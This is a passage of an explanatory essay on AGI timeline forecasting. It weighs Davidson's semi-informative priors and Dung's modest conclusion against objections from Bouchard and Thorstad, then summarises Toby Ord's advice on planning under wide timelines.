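It would be an appeal to ignorance to argue that AGI is coming because nobody has proved that it can't. Dung's modest conclusion avoids this fallacy because it only limits how sure we may be that AGI won't come. His critics can commit the same fallacy by inferring that AGI won't come because nobody has shown how to build it. Anyone who derives a substantial probability of AGI from ignorance alone can also fairly be accused of it. Davidson's model bases its probability on the record of other research programmes, and someone who rejects his comparisons should say which others are better.

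A related worry is that this reasoning would also support implausible conclusions. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing Davidson's work, points out that his approach should apply equally to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends lives faster than people age. It is unclear why it would not also apply to the philosopher's stone, the substance with which alchemists hoped to turn lead into gold.

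Davidson replies that the inputs would differ. No serious scientific field is looking for the philosopher's stone, people searched for a very long time without success, and less effort goes into it than before. He would also put a much higher probability on the stone being impossible. This last difference matters most. If we gave alchemy a 1 in 300 chance of success in its first year, then counted two thousand years of failure, the formula would still give it about a 3 per cent chance of success in the next 74 years. We are confident it won't succeed because chemistry explains why no potion can change one element into another. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a machine can't be generally intelligent, and the human brain is evidence that general intelligence is physically possible.

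For technologies such as life extension, it is better to accept the consequence. If a serious field is working on something and no one knows of a barrier, we shouldn't be 99 per cent sure that it will fail this century. This makes the modest conclusion less remarkable, because it puts AGI in a large class of ambitious projects that might succeed. AGI differs from most of them because there is evidence that current methods have already come part of the way.

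### Uncertainty that resists numbers

Some people think that trying to estimate the probability of AGI is misguided. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls its method useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Bouchard, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, argues more generally that guessing at the probability of new science is nearly pointless, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it.

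Deutsch's point that nobody can describe tomorrow's theory today doesn't rule out estimating whether a field will reach a goal. For example, we can expect mathematicians to resolve some of today's conjectures within fifty years, even though we don't know the proofs. Davidson uses yearly trials, like lottery draws, to spread probability over the years, not to describe literally how AI research works. He says these probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, which different people can set differently.

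The objection still has some force, since the figures for 2100 vary so much with the starting point. A person who distrusts single numbers could give a range instead, such as 2 to 50 per cent. They then couldn't say that AGI is likely or that its chance is negligible, which is also what the modest conclusion implies. Someone who thinks that the future of science has no meaningful probabilities could refuse to give any number, but that excludes low numbers as well as high ones, so they couldn't say that AGI has less than one chance in a thousand.

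### Extraordinary growth

An argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, who is often sceptical in these debates, may seem to refute the modest conclusion directly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He writes that it is not enough to show that something is physically possible, that our evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. Until its supporters offer stronger evidence, he thinks we should give it a low probability.

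Thorstad has in mind the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, not the claim that someone will build AGI. He illustrates how strong this claim is with philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which machine intelligence takes seven and a half months to double but is already a thousand times its starting level, and heading for infinity, just before the end of month 18. For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that AI may meaningfully approach human intelligence. Dung says that his own case doesn't depend on such an explosion. A system could meet his definition of AGI after decades of slow progress and then improve no further.

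Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before we look at the specific evidence. Whether AGI by 2100 is extraordinary in this sense depends on the prior we choose. Davidson's preferred range gives it a prior probability between 6.5 and 30 per cent, which makes it uncertain but hardly extraordinary. A claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in a year and a half has no comparable record to support it.

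Thorstad's argument does bear on the ambitious conclusion, because Dung's projection of computing power is also a claim about sustained growth. Ten orders of magnitude in 75 years means growth of about 36 per cent a year. Thorstad warns against extending such trends. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that implied an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad also cites a study of Moore's law, which found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The trend continued only because companies spent far more on research. If Dung's projection fails for reasons like these, scaling becomes a less likely route to AGI, but the chance of reaching it by another route may not change.

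### Seven years and seventy-four

In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, comparing it to the chance that a minor-party candidate wins the US presidency. Bouchard argues that large language models won't scale to AGI, so AGI will require a new paradigm, which nobody has yet identified. Even if somebody found one soon, Bouchard thinks it would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

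A commenter replied that in 2018, the kind of language model that now dominates AI had been described in little more than a paper or two, and the best systems couldn't pass a school science test. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on such models, which could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. The commenter added that a new paradigm might mature even faster, since researchers now have more computing power and better software, and would start at roughly even odds that one could go from obscurity to AGI within seven years.

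Bouchard answered that those seven years had produced language models, not AGI, so they don't show that any paradigm can reach AGI in that time. Deep learning took much longer, succeeding about four decades after the invention of backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks. Yann LeCun has said that his own alternative to language models would take at least a decade and probably much longer. These are good reasons to doubt the even odds. But Bouchard described the estimate for a new paradigm as an intuition from watching AI progress, which is weak support for a figure as extreme as 1 in 1,000.

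Even a small doubt about such a low estimate can raise it several times over. Bouchard claimed to be more than 95 per cent confident in it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the right figure is 10 per cent, the combined probability is about 0.6 per cent, six times the stated limit. Part of Bouchard's case has also weakened in the year since. Bouchard cited the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best AI systems then scored under 30 per cent, but GPT-6.2 has now solved nearly all of them.

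Still, AGI is much easier to rule out over a few years than over a century. Davidson's model, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives a 1.6 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2032, even without using evidence about current systems. Someone who has studied those systems and found serious gaps could reasonably give a lower figure, but knowing about those gaps would help little in predicting the 2070s. If 2032 ends without AGI, the same model gives a 15 per cent chance by 2100, compared with 17 per cent today.

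The difference is larger if AGI still lacks several ingredients. Davidson considers a case in which researchers have sought each missing ingredient since 1956 and need all of them. He assumes that the ingredients are independent and applies Laplace's generous rule to each. With three missing, the chance of finding them all by the end of 2032 is about 1 in 2,100, which is below Bouchard's limit. By 2100, the chance is 13 per cent, and still nearly 3 per cent if the first-year chance for each ingredient was only 1 in 100. So a person can agree with Bouchard about the next few years and still be unable to rule out AGI this century.

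### Planning without a date

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that people who can't settle such disputes shouldn't choose between short timelines and long ones, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure that their own camp is right. Many of them are also individually unsure. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

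Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, loosely defining it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, leaving a one in ten chance that it arrives more than a century from now. He is much less sure about the date than about whether it will come this century, so his wide interval is no reason to think it unlikely by 2100. Disagreement among experts also doesn't prove that the truth lies within the range of their forecasts, because they rely on much of the same evidence and could all be wrong in the same direction.

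His advice doesn't depend on accepting his median. He says policymakers tend to make two mistakes with an uncertain date. Both treat an unlikely outcome as a negligible one. Some policymakers pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, which may not happen until it is too late to do much.

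Ord recommends that governments and academics prepare more for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may instead neglect projects that take five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for instance, needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps roughly 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk.
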